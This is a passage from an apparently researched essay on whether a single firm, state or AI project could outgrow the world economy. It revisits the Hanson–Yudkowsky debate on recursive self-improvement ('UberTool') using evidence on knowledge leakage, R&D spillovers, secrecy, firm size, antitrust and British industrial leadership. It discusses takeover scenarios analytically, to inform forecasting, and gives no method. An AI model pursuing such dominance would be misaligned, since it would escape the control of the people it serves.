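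Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant because only gains that go into the next round of tools can compound. He noted that some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. He thought a mouse would have mattered much more if every click raised its user's IQ by a point.

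Both explanations predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure does not favor either one. If a small team's tools did most of the inventing, Yudkowsky would expect the team to pull ahead of the world, while Hanson would expect it still to need many small improvements from outside. Engelbart's team also lost its funding, which could have ended a promising cycle of self-improvement before it sped up. But the team had worked with its own tools for years by then, and if they had made it dramatically more productive, it should have found new backers more easily.

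### Data and software that firms keep to themselves

Many firms keep their best tools for their own use. Yudkowsky pointed out that any company that refuses to sell its source code does this, but he considered it a small advantage on top of the progress from the outside world. For large firms, the advantage may be bigger than he thought.

The American retailer Walmart, for example, invested early in systems that recorded what each store sold and used the records to restock the shelves. Rivals could buy the same scanners and disks, but not Walmart's software or its years of experience with it. Better-stocked shelves attracted more customers, whose purchases produced more records and more money to spend on software. Hanson's loop ran largely inside one company, with much less leaking out than with printing.

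Additional records add less value as they accumulate. With 100 times as many sales records, a retailer can estimate average demand for a product only ten times as precisely, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Extra data remains useful for longer when the product is rare or the town is small. Some leading companies also decide that selling access to their tools is worth more than keeping them secret. Amazon rents computing power and storage to other companies, including Netflix, which competes with Amazon's video service.

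Even the largest firms in an industry usually have to compete with one another, and none comes close to being a dominant actor. Walmart's sales of $681 billion in its 2025 financial year equalled about 0.6% of world output, and even that overstates its size because most of the money went to suppliers. The advantage Walmart gets from its software also stays mostly within retailing, because a system for restocking shops is of little use for designing aircraft or medicines. A firm would be much harder to contain if its private tools made it better at inventing in every industry, and the tools Engelbart was trying to build were closer to that kind.

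## How inventions leak and how little inventors keep

The first explanation for why no growth loop has made one actor dominant is that ideas are nonrival and hard to keep, so a loop that runs on them tends to spread through the whole economy instead of staying with whoever started it. Walmart's rivals never saw its restocking software, but most inventions are harder to hide. Anyone can buy a new plough and take it apart, for example. In his debate book with Yudkowsky, Hanson argues that farming and industry had less one-sided results than the origin of life mainly because information leaked more easily.

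The explanation combines two effects that are easy to confuse. An inventor cannot charge buyers for everything an invention is worth to them, and other inventors learn from it. The economists Jones and Williams treat these effects separately in a model of research and growth. A firm might pass nearly all of an invention's value on to its customers and still be the only one that knows how to make it. It would then have less profit to reinvest, but its rivals would be no closer to catching up until they learned how to make the invention too.

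### How knowledge gets out

Inventions leak most directly through imitation. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that the product does not reveal. Venice forbade its glassmakers to leave on pain of death, but some left anyway, because a glassmaker with no local competitors could get rich. In 1957, eight researchers left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory in California and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. In 1968, two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild to found Intel.

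Some knowledge spreads because its owners publish it. Scientists publish to build their reputations, and patent holders must describe their inventions in return for a temporary monopoly, which now usually lasts 20 years. Anyone can learn from the description immediately and use the invention freely once the patent expires. Public research also reaches private firms, though slowly. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* links US government spending on non-defence research and development (R&D) to later productivity growth in business. It estimates that fully funding the research increases in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 would raise productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more.

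Suppliers and customers also spread ideas. If a brewery helps its vat maker fix a leaking valve, the vat maker can sell the better valve to other breweries. Hanson lists dependence on suppliers among the things that keep a winner's lead small. He also lists shared standards, because a competitor can make better use of a leaked design if its own parts already fit.

Firms learn from their neighbours too. *On the Estimation of Cross-Firm Productivity Spillovers with an Application to FDI* (2023) finds that most Chinese makers of electrical machinery benefit when other firms in the same province and industry become more productive. Firms that learn more from domestic neighbours seem to learn less from foreign-owned ones, which suggests that a firm can absorb only so much at a time. The evidence is weaker across borders. *Recovering latent linkage structures and spillover effects with structural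 breaks* (2025) calls estimates of research spillovers between countries "elusive", partly because it is unclear which channels carry them.

### The 2% estimate

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He measured innovation by non-farm productivity growth, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. If innovators kept much of the gain, profits should jump when productivity does, because costs would fall further than prices, but Nordhaus found only a weak link between the two. Innovators at first kept about 7% of the savings, and he judged that competition then eroded their share by about 20% a year.

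The 2.2% follows almost directly from these two numbers. The savings go on indefinitely, while the innovator's cut shrinks from 7% to less than 1% within ten years. To add up gains from different years, economists count later ones at a discount. In a simple version of the calculation, with a discount rate of 9%, the innovator's share of the total is

7% × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2%

The share would still be only 3.3% if competition eroded profits half as fast, and 7% if profits never eroded. The 7% happens to match Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figure for American railway companies.

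Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and came to the same conclusion. The fallacy is to assume that an inventor gains about as much from an invention as the world does. If an alchemist learned to turn lead into gold, others would soon copy the method, and the price of gold would fall to little more than that of lead.

Some of Nordhaus's choices lower the figure. Productivity also grows because of university science, foreign inventions and small improvements that nobody tries to sell, so part of the gain came from sources that no American innovator could have charged for. He also counts only profits above a normal return, which leaves out the income that covers an innovator's costs. Commenters on the forum post *R&D is a huge externality* point out that what he calls innovation is very different from what companies report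 as research spending, some of which is ordinary engineering.

They also ask whether the share is the right measure, since a firm would rather have 2% of an enormous gain than 98% of a small one. This is a good objection, because a small firm that kept 2% of a trillion-dollar gain would have $20 billion and would have grown far faster than the world. But keeping such a small share limits a firm more as it grows. Even if one firm made every invention in the world, keeping 2% of the gains would only move its share of world output towards 2%. To get a larger share, it would have to keep more of each gain or use its profits to buy what other people own.

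### Returns to the firm and to everyone else

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) studied how 705 American firms fared from the early 1980s to 2001 when other firms did more research. These effects are hard to measure because another firm's research can help a company by teaching it something or hurt it by taking its customers, and the two may cancel out.

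To separate the benefit a firm gets from other firms' research from the harm it suffers when competitors do more research, the study measures how close each pair of firms is in technology and in the market. Firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. A firm should benefit when another firm that patents in the same fields but sells to different customers does more research. It should suffer when the extra research is done by a firm that competes for its customers using different technology. The study also uses changes in tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others, to check that research was causing these effects and not just rising in good times.

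Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimate that an extra dollar of research adds 57.7 cents a year to the output of all firms together and is worth 13.6 cents a year to the firm that pays for it. Their formulas also show how the money divides up:

- About 54 cents of the extra output comes from other firms that use similar technology.
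- The firm that did the research adds only about 3.5 cents of new output.
- It gains a further 10 cents at the expense of its competitors.

By this estimate, a firm profits from research mostly by winning business from rivals, while nearly all the new output appears outside the firm. Both returns were about the same in 2015 as in 1985. The calculation is rough because it treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected, and assumes that lost output accounts for half the damage research does to competitors' market value.

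Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that the older method overstates what an innovator gains by taking sales from competitors. It credits the innovator with the full price of those sales, without subtracting the cost of the workers and materials needed to make the extra goods. Using the same estimates of technology spillovers but calculating profit differently, Okumura estimates that the social return is 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under the older method in the same model economy.

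| Study | Private return | Social return | Private as share of social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 20.7% | 55.0% | 38% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 13.6% | 57.7% | 24% |
| Okumura | – | 6.24 times private | 16% |

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022) compares the whole economy's growth with its spending on innovation, so it doesn't need to trace who benefited from whose inventions. Suppose a country spends 2.7% of a year's output on research and becomes permanently 1.8% richer as a result. At a discount rate of 5%, the gain is worth 36% of a year's output, or about 13 times the cost. The multiple is smaller if growth also depends on spending not recorded as research, but the study still finds very large returns on conservative assumptions. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), which draws on 32 papers from its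 research network, also finds social returns well above private ones and attributes the difference mainly to spillovers.

The private shares in the table are far above Nordhaus's 2%, partly because the studies measure different things. They measure how an extra dollar of research changes firms' output, and they count sales taken from rivals as part of the private return. Nordhaus counts all productivity growth, including benefits that reach consumers decades after the profits have gone. Estimating the leakage parameter *s* from the two-actor model would require knowing how much of a leader's knowledge reaches its closest rival, which none of these figures measures. Much of the 54 cents may go to firms that do not compete with the inventor. For instance, a tractor maker's discoveries might mostly help companies that build lorries.

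Small firms also spread less knowledge. Bloom and colleagues find that small firms' research has lower social returns because more of it is in technological niches. A small team working in a niche would therefore leak little to others, but it could also learn little from them.

### Is secrecy worth the cost?

These averages come from firms that mostly sell what they invent, but UberTool planned to keep its best tools to itself. In their 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well this could work.

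Hanson thought inventors usually lose more from secrecy than they gain. He argued that a programming language with many users improves faster because more people help to improve it. A company that builds its own language can tailor it to its needs but loses that help. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because it also learns from people who leave other companies. Hanson later added that a project that shares nothing also gives up revenue it could have used to grow. He made an exception for technology with a strong and immediate military use during a total war.

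Yudkowsky found this plausible, but only as plausible as the economic argument that wars should never happen because both sides would be better off without them. He could not think of any industry in which firms traded discoveries with one another but kept them from outsiders. He considered what happened in Silicon Valley an accidental side effect, "a lesser form of publication". He said that organisations willing to spend a bit more could keep their secrets. When Hanson asked why firms did not do so, Yudkowsky replied that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, did so successfully.

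He also joked that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. If a team can do that, it loses much less through secrecy than Hanson suggested, since it can still read other people's papers and hire the people they trained. Hanson answered that firms learn much of what they get from one another when their people mix, for example at conferences or by working in the same city, and that people who mix tend to share their own firm's ideas too.

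Companies rely heavily on secrecy. In a 1994 survey of American manufacturers' laboratories by Wesley Cohen and colleagues, managers considered it effective for about half of their new products, compared with about a third for patents. But when Mansfield asked 100 American firms in the 1980s how quickly information leaked, he found that rivals generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. A year's lead is worth little to a firm that grows by 10% a year, but it would be worth far more to one that doubled every month. Hanson agreed in the debate that the importance of a lead depends on how long it lasts relative to how fast the world economy is growing.

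Yudkowsky was right that the NSA can keep secrets. In the 1970s it already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking codes, and when IBM researchers found the method for themselves, it persuaded them to keep quiet. Outside researchers did not publish it until about 1990. British government codebreakers also kept a discovery secret, but their lead lasted only a few years. By 1973 they had worked out how strangers could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and they kept it secret until 1997. American academics invented the same technique independently and published it in the late 1970s.

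Military secrets have a similar record. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so well that nobody knows it today. The weapon helped save Constantinople from sieges, but it did not give the empire control over its rivals. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the American project while working on it.

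These cases fit Hanson's argument about lumpiness fairly well. A team with thirty secret insights may have only a small lead if its rivals have thirty of their own, but a single decisive insight, such as how to build an atomic bomb, can put a team far ahead until others learn it.

### Rivals who shared their designs

The economic historian Robert Allen's 1983 account of ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England, is a better answer to Yudkowsky's question about firms that share with one another than the one Hanson gave. These firms improved their blast furnaces between the 1850s and the 1870s. When one built a taller furnace or used a hotter blast of air, it told others how much fuel it had saved, in conversation and in papers to engineering societies. The next firm to build went a little further. Furnace heights rose from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and no single firm had to pay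 for all the experiments.

Allen suggested several reasons for this openness. Secrets were hard to keep, because the same engineers designed furnaces for different firms and wanted credit for their work. Some ironmakers also owned local ore, which became more valuable as the whole district's furnaces improved. Cornish mines were similarly open, and many of their investors had shares in more than one mine. From 1811 a monthly report published the performance of the mines' pumping engines, and over the next three decades the work the engines did per bushel of coal roughly tripled.

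These groups published their results, so outsiders could learn from them too. Among American steel minimills in the 1980s, Eric von Hippel found something closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Engineers at competing mills helped one another with technical problems and expected help in return, so those who never returned it could stop receiving it. Firms also make such exchanges by contract. Lucking and colleagues mention joint research ventures and cross-licensing, in which companies let one another use their patents.

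A closed circle of this kind makes it hard for any member to leave the others behind, although the members together might outgrow everyone outside. Sharing also depends on what the members are competing for. The ironmakers sold into a large market, where a rival's cheaper furnace did not put them out of business. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that competitors share more when they expect gradual rewards and less when they think the first to succeed will take everything. If he is right, firms may stop sharing just when one of them has a real chance of becoming dominant.

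### When knowledge stays where it is

Distance used to be the most effective barrier to the spread of inventions, as the long separation of the Americas and Australia from Eurasia showed. Today the barrier is more often skill that people cannot put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and they often still needed many attempts. If only a few people have such skill and they all work for one employer, rivals can have the full design and still be unable to use it.

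The law can also keep people from using what they know. James Watt's steam engine patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, let him and his partner Matthew Boulton block competing designs such as Jonathan Hornblower's two-cylinder engine. They became rich, although other makers still built most of Britain's engines. Employment contracts can also slow the spread of knowledge by forbidding staff to join a competitor. California's courts refuse to enforce most such agreements, which is partly why knowledge leaks between Silicon Valley firms, but another government could choose to enforce them.

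Finally, followers may be unable or unwilling to adopt what they learn. The Ottoman government did not license a press to print Turkish in Arabic script until 1727, more than 270 years after Gutenberg set up his press. People in a poor country may understand how an efficient factory works but lack the reliable electricity to run it. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though the delay was shorter for newer ones. Delays like these can keep much of the world poor for generations, but they do less to make one actor dominant, because a few capable rivals are enough to end an inventor's lead.

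## Why leading firms do not grow without limit

Even a firm that kept every secret would find it hard to outgrow the rest of the world. Its inventions would improve only part of what people buy, and its suppliers would share in its success. Its managers would have more and more to supervise, and a government might break it up.

### What decides the size of a lead

In 2008 Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best firm gets ahead when several compete to make the next version of a product, such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone. The larger the lead, the more the losers should worry that they will not get another chance. The list appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book. The table below groups the factors by effect.

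| Factor | Effect on the lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Wider | Some firms have more to spend than others |
| Cumulative advantage | Wider | Winning once helps a firm win again |
| Grabbing it first | Wider | Something valuable is cheap to seize and defend |
| Effort | Wider | Results differ more after longer or costlier work |
| Lumpy design | Wider | Quality depends on a few crucial choices |
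| Legal barriers | Wider | The law stops firms from sharing designs or parts |
| Sensitivity to quality | Wider | Buyers desert a slightly worse product |
| Network effects | Wider | Buyers want whatever other people use |
| Dependence on one another | Narrower | The winner's suppliers gain too |
| Leaks | Narrower | Rivals copy the best firm |
| Shared standards | Narrower | Rivals can use what they copy |
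| Antitrust | Narrower | Society limits how much a few firms can win |
| Many niches | Narrower | Each firm can suit different customers |
| More competitors | Either | The leader is further above average but closer to second place |
| Shared ownership | Either | Firms mind losing less, but also share more information |

The effect of extra competitors is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose product quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The better of two firms then beats the other by about 11 points on average. The best of 100 firms beats the average firm by 25 points, but the runner-up by less than 4. In a crowded industry, even a very good leader usually has a close rival. (If quality sometimes takes extreme values, which a bell curve makes very rare, the best firm can be far ahead even in a crowd.)

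Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's factors and added that a lead can grow if competitors have very different designs, or if a firm's output quickly becomes an input to its own work, which he called "recursivity". He thought that these two factors, along with cumulative advantage, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's laboratory did not. He also mentioned factors that other people stress, such as that competitors might sign binding agreements to share their winnings, or that a successful competitor might split into several independent ones. Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, but he was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

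Most of the factors that widen a lead are weak for lawnmowers. How well a mower works depends on many small choices about its blade, motor and handle. Several brands buy engines from the same maker, Briggs & Stratton, so a better engine can help them all. Rivals can take a new model apart to learn how it works. People with small gardens also want different machines from people with fields. Batteries are the main exception. Someone who owns one brand's cordless drill has a reason to buy a mower that takes the same battery, which favours brands that already have many customers. A firm could lead the market this way, but it would gain little power outside gardening.

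### Many small steps

Hanson defends his view of lumpiness in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, arguing that most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones. He says that the most-cited research papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that this pattern is much the same in every field. He also says that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and that the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He adds that a big idea takes effect gradually because it depends on many small ones.

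Citations are a loose measure of progress, because a paper can be useful without being famous. Industrial history is more direct evidence. John Enos found that in oil refining, later improvements to a new process cut costs more than its introduction did. At most of the DuPont rayon factories that Samuel Hollander studied, minor changes together cut costs more than major ones did.

Studies of the value of inventions give Hanson less support. In 2000, F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight sets of data on patents and other innovations. The most valuable tenth accounted for 48% to 93% of the total value, depending on the set, so innovation is quite lumpy in financial terms. Still, the top tenth of a thousand patents is a hundred patents, usually with many different owners, and a firm that has one great success may not have the next.

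The economic gain from a breakthrough in one field is also limited by how much the economy spends on that field. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) makes this point about nanotechnology. At the time, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP, and manufacturing equipment for about 5%. If atom-scale machines made this equipment almost free, they would directly save only about 5% of GDP, unless they also automated the rest of manufacturing. The total gain could be larger, since cheap equipment might make new products possible, but inventing those products would take further work.

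### Suppliers who share the gains

In the same essay, Hanson argues that a group that cuts itself off gives up the specialised trade that made the modern world rich. He thinks a small group could take over the world only if it had a technology it could keep improving without advances from elsewhere, and if great progress in that technology alone were enough for a takeover. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

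The chip designer Nvidia is a leader whose suppliers have gained along with it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's main AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. In Fortune's latest ranking of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, Nvidia rose 38 places to 28th, TSMC rose 44 places to 82nd, and ASML appeared for the first time, at 453rd. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's competitors, so what it learns from Nvidia's orders can help them too.

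Some leading firms give their suppliers much less of the gain. A retailer as large as Walmart can make suppliers compete with one another and keep more for itself. A firm can also try to make its own inputs, as Henry Ford did in the 1920s. His River Rouge factory near Detroit made its own steel and glass, and he bought a huge area of Brazilian rainforest to grow rubber for tyres. But his company lacked the skills to grow rubber. Leaf disease and labour disputes ruined the plantation, and the company sold it in 1945 at a loss of about $20 million.

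### The cost of running a large firm

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as paying someone outside to do it. The cost of organising tasks inside the firm tends to rise as it grows, partly because information has to pass through more people.

Suppose each manager supervises eight people and a tenth of the important information is lost at each level. In a firm with four levels below the chief executive, about 4,000 people work at the bottom and 66% of the information reaches them. With seven levels, about 2 million people work at the bottom and 48% reaches them. The loss is serious, but it grows slowly relative to the workforce, which becomes eight times larger with each added level. Better records and software can reduce the loss.

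The evidence suggests that spreading into many industries is a bigger problem than size. In surveys, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and colleagues found that large firms are better managed on average than small ones. But Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated in 1995 that American firms active in several industries were worth 13% to 15% less than separate firms in those industries would have been. Later researchers attributed part of this gap to the kinds of firms that chose to diversify.

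General Motors, which overtook Ford in the late 1920s, let its car divisions make many of their own decisions. Such independence makes a large firm easier to run, but it also makes the firm less of a single actor.

### Why weaker firms survive

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same amounts of labour, equipment and materials. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one.

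Many less productive firms survive for years because customers do not always switch to the most productive one. Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete points to distance as one reason. Concrete starts to set during delivery, so builders need a plant nearby, and an inefficient plant with no close rivals can stay in business. The least efficient plants are less likely to survive where plants are close together. Cheaper transport can therefore help a leading firm by removing the protection that distance gives its weaker rivals.

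Leaders also tend to lose their advantage. A factory that is more productive than its competitors typically keeps between 60% and 80% of that advantage a year later. At that rate, it would keep at most a third after five years. The largest firms do not usually grow fastest, either. Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, and later studies of American manufacturers found that small firms that survived grew somewhat faster than large ones. The cumulative advantage that a runaway leader would need seems weak in most industries.

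### Standard Oil

Standard Oil was an exception for about a decade. When John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in Ohio in 1870, it had at most about a tenth of American oil refining. In early 1872 it bought 22 of its 26 Cleveland competitors within about six weeks. Railways gave it secret discounts because its shipments were large and regular. The discounts helped it undersell other refiners, many of which it also bought. By 1880 it had about 90% of the market. Customers also gained, because the price of kerosene fell by about two-thirds between 1870 and 1885.

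Standard Oil's share then fell to about 64% by 1911. Prospectors found large new oilfields, most famously at Spindletop in Texas in 1901, and these supported new companies such as Gulf and Texaco. Abroad, Standard faced competition from Russian oil and from Royal Dutch Shell. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to be split into 34 parts. Like International Harvester, Standard had lost much of its share before a court forced it to change. But governments had already contributed to this decline, because Texas's strict antitrust laws made Standard cautious there just as the new fields were opening.

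The break-up of Standard Oil changed less than it might have, because the same shareholders owned all the new companies at first. Rockefeller became much richer as their share prices rose. Even before the break-up, Standard had never come close to dominating the whole economy. Its profit of about $83 million in 1906 was roughly 0.3% of US output.

Yudkowsky noted that the effect of antitrust depends partly on how quickly the authorities can act. The federal case against Standard Oil took four and a half years, in which a firm that doubled every year would have grown more than twentyfold. Courts may also decline to break up a monopoly. In 2025 an American judge refused to make Google sell its web browser, even though he had found that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Antitrust also requires a government stronger than the firm, and there is no comparable authority to break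 up a state that grows too strong.

### Have the leaders pulled away?

Some evidence suggests that leading firms have become harder to catch. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used US census data on 676 industries from 1982 to 2012. Over that period, the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose on average by about 14 percentage points in retail and about 6 points in manufacturing.

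The study attributes rising concentration to markets becoming more "winner takes most". When customers can easily compare prices online, a slightly better firm wins far more of them. Expensive software also favours large firms, which can spread its cost over more sales. Autor and colleagues considered whether weaker antitrust enforcement was to blame, but concentration had also risen in Europe, where the authorities were tougher. The industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth, which suggests that many leading firms were winning by being better.

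But the leaders also became more specialised. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average, and by 2012 it was active in fewer than nine. A firm among the top four in one industry became less likely to be among the top four in another. Amazon, which has expanded into many industries, is an exception.

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics to trace the rise in American corporate concentration back to 1918. The largest 0.1% of corporations held 47% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88% by 2018. That 0.1% now includes several thousand firms, so their combined share does not imply that any one of them dominates. According to the study, the trend also tends to be weaker among the very largest firms, such as the top 20.

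Gutiérrez and Philippon (2020) found in *Some Facts about Dominant Firms* that the domestic sales of the 20 largest US firms had stayed at roughly the same share of GDP for 40 years, and that the world's 100 largest firms had not grown faster than the world economy since 2000. They argue that the largest firms only seem to have grown because researchers compare a firm's worldwide sales with its home country's output. Apple's worldwide sales in 2017 equalled 1.18% of US GDP, but its US sales equalled only 0.5%. In 1987, three years after the government broke up AT&T, the company's sales equalled 1.05% of GDP and were almost entirely domestic.

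Gutiérrez and Philippon also found that the most valuable firm in an American industry was worth about 75% more than the next, and that this gap had not been growing. The largest firms' productivity advantage had not grown since the mid-1990s either. These findings are compatible with the census results if leading firms have gained share in their own industries while withdrawing from others. The data end before the AI boom of the 2020s.

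### The dispute over markups

A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimate that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. Most of the rise came from firms whose markups were already high, while the typical firm's markup hardly changed.

Autor and colleagues connect this to wages with a simple formula:

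labour's share of a firm's value added = α / markup

Here α (alpha) measures how much labour matters in production. If α is 0.66, workers receive 60% of value added at a firm with a markup of 1.1 but only 44% at one with a markup of 1.5. When sales shift to firms with high markups, workers' share of value added across the economy falls even if no firm changes its own markup.

Critics think De Loecker and colleagues overstate the rise in markups by leaving out overheads. A software company may spend billions on developing a program and almost nothing on each extra copy, so a high markup need not mean a high profit. James Traina found that most of the increase disappeared when he included marketing and management costs. Kwon and colleagues find no long-term trend in American firms' profits as a share of sales, although that share rose slightly after the 1980s. But *Fading Stars* (Gutierrez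 and Philippon, 2019) finds that the largest firms became more profitable, even as their contribution to US productivity growth fell from about 0.72 percentage points a year before 2000 to 0.43 afterwards.

Higher profits give a leading firm more money to invest. But a firm usually earns a high markup by keeping its price up, which means selling less than it could. A firm that wanted to take over as much of the economy as possible would cut its prices, as UberTool planned to do.

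### How large are the largest firms?

Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up more than 21% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record* (2026). Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect for decades to come, so this figure does not measure the three firms' share of current production.

Sales are also misleading, because they include what a firm pays its suppliers. In an extreme example from Tellusant's *America's Largest Enterprises in 2025*, someone sells a pen for a trillion and one dollars and buys it back for a trillion. The seller has over a trillion dollars in sales but has added only one dollar of value. Value added leaves out purchases from other firms, which makes it comparable with a country's GDP. The UN's trade and development agency estimates it by adding a firm's wages and benefits,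 depreciation and pre-tax profit.

UNCTAD's *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002) ranks Exxon, a descendant of Standard Oil, as the largest multinational in 2000 by value added. Its value added of $63 billion was about 0.2% of world output. The 100 largest multinationals together accounted for 4.3%, up from 3.5% in 1990, so even all 100 merged would have been far from a dominant actor.

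Amazon is now the world's largest company by revenue, with sales of $717 billion in 2025, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Walmart dethroned from top rank in Fortune 500*. *Comparing Country and Company Size* estimates that Amazon's value added would rank it 63rd among countries, slightly above Finland. This measure of value added is mostly gross profit, so the comparison is rough. If half of Amazon's sales were value added, the company would account for about 0.3% of world output. The profits of the world's 500 largest companies, which Fortune puts at $3.39 trillion, equal about 3% of world output.

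Amazon first entered the Fortune 500 just over 20 years ago, at number 492, according to GeekWire's *Amazon knocks Walmart from the top spot on Fortune 500*. Its sales grew about 25% a year on average between 2001 and 2025, but only 12% in 2025. If its value added kept growing 12% a year while the world economy grew 5%, Amazon would need about 80 years to reach half of world output. Earlier leaders did not sustain such growth. General Motors, for example, once topped the Fortune 500 but is no longer in the top ten.

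A firm can have more power than its output suggests if others cannot easily replace what it makes. Carmakers, phone companies and armed forces around the world would suffer if TSMC stopped making chips. But TSMC would lose its income at once, and it has no army to protect its factories from a state that wanted to seize them.

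## Empires, industrial leaders and the later spread of income

States are a harder test of Hanson's claim than firms because a state can use its army to seize what it did not produce. Britain and then the United States also led the world in industry, so each had strong self-reinforcing growth at home and the means to turn wealth into power.

| Share of world output | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1998 |
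|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| United States | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.1% | 27.3% | 21.9% |
| Western Europe, with Britain | 23.6% | 33.6% | 33.5% | 26.3% | 20.6% |
| China | 32.9% | 17.2% | 8.9% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| India | 16.0% | 12.2% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 5.0% |

These shares are calculated from the totals in Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*, which adjust for price differences between countries. Until 1913, India includes what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's figures for years before 1870 contain a good deal of guesswork.

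### Britain at its height

Britain's share of world output peaked at about 9% around 1870, but its share of manufacturing was much higher. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made 1.9% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 22.9% in 1880 (estimates also included in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*). Britain also had over 40% of the world's shipping capacity in 1820, according to Maddison (2001) in *The Impact of Western Development on the Rest of the World*.

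The British Empire was far larger than Britain. In 1913 it had 412 million people, about 23% of the world's population, and three-quarters of them lived in India. Around 1920, after Britain took over German and Ottoman territories, the empire covered roughly a quarter of the world's land. Bursa's *How Economic Powers Have Changed in 200 Years* puts the output of Britain and its colonies at 23.8% of the world total in 1845.

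The British Empire reached its greatest extent after it had lost its economic lead. By 1913 the United States alone produced slightly more than Britain, India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand combined. Treating the empire as one actor also overstates Britain's control, because Canada, Australia and New Zealand largely governed themselves.

Even at its height, Britain could not have imposed its will on all other states together. From 1889 it officially aimed to have a navy as strong as the next two combined, and its army was small by European standards.

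### Why the lead did not last

Between 1820 and 1870, Britain's output grew by about 2% a year and the rest of the world's by about 0.8%. If that gap had lasted, Britain would have been producing half of world output by around 2060. But from 1870 to 1913, the world economy grew slightly faster than Britain's.

Britain tried to keep its methods at home by law, forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. This was UberTool's plan on a national scale, and it worked badly. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left secretly for America in 1789 and helped to build a mill in Rhode Island from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building spinning machines in Belgium by 1799. Many others followed, and *Thinking about Technology and Institutions* (Mokyr, 2002) describes how English and Scottish engineers taught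 people on the Continent what Britain had learned.

From the 1870s, investors also put about half of Britain's savings into other countries, often into railways. By 1913 these foreign assets were worth one and a half times Britain's annual output, and the income from them made the country about 9% richer. A saver who bought Argentine railway bonds wanted a good return and had no reason to care whether Britain stayed ahead of Argentina. Britain had no equivalent of an UberTool firm's owner, who would be in charge of reinvesting the firm's profits.

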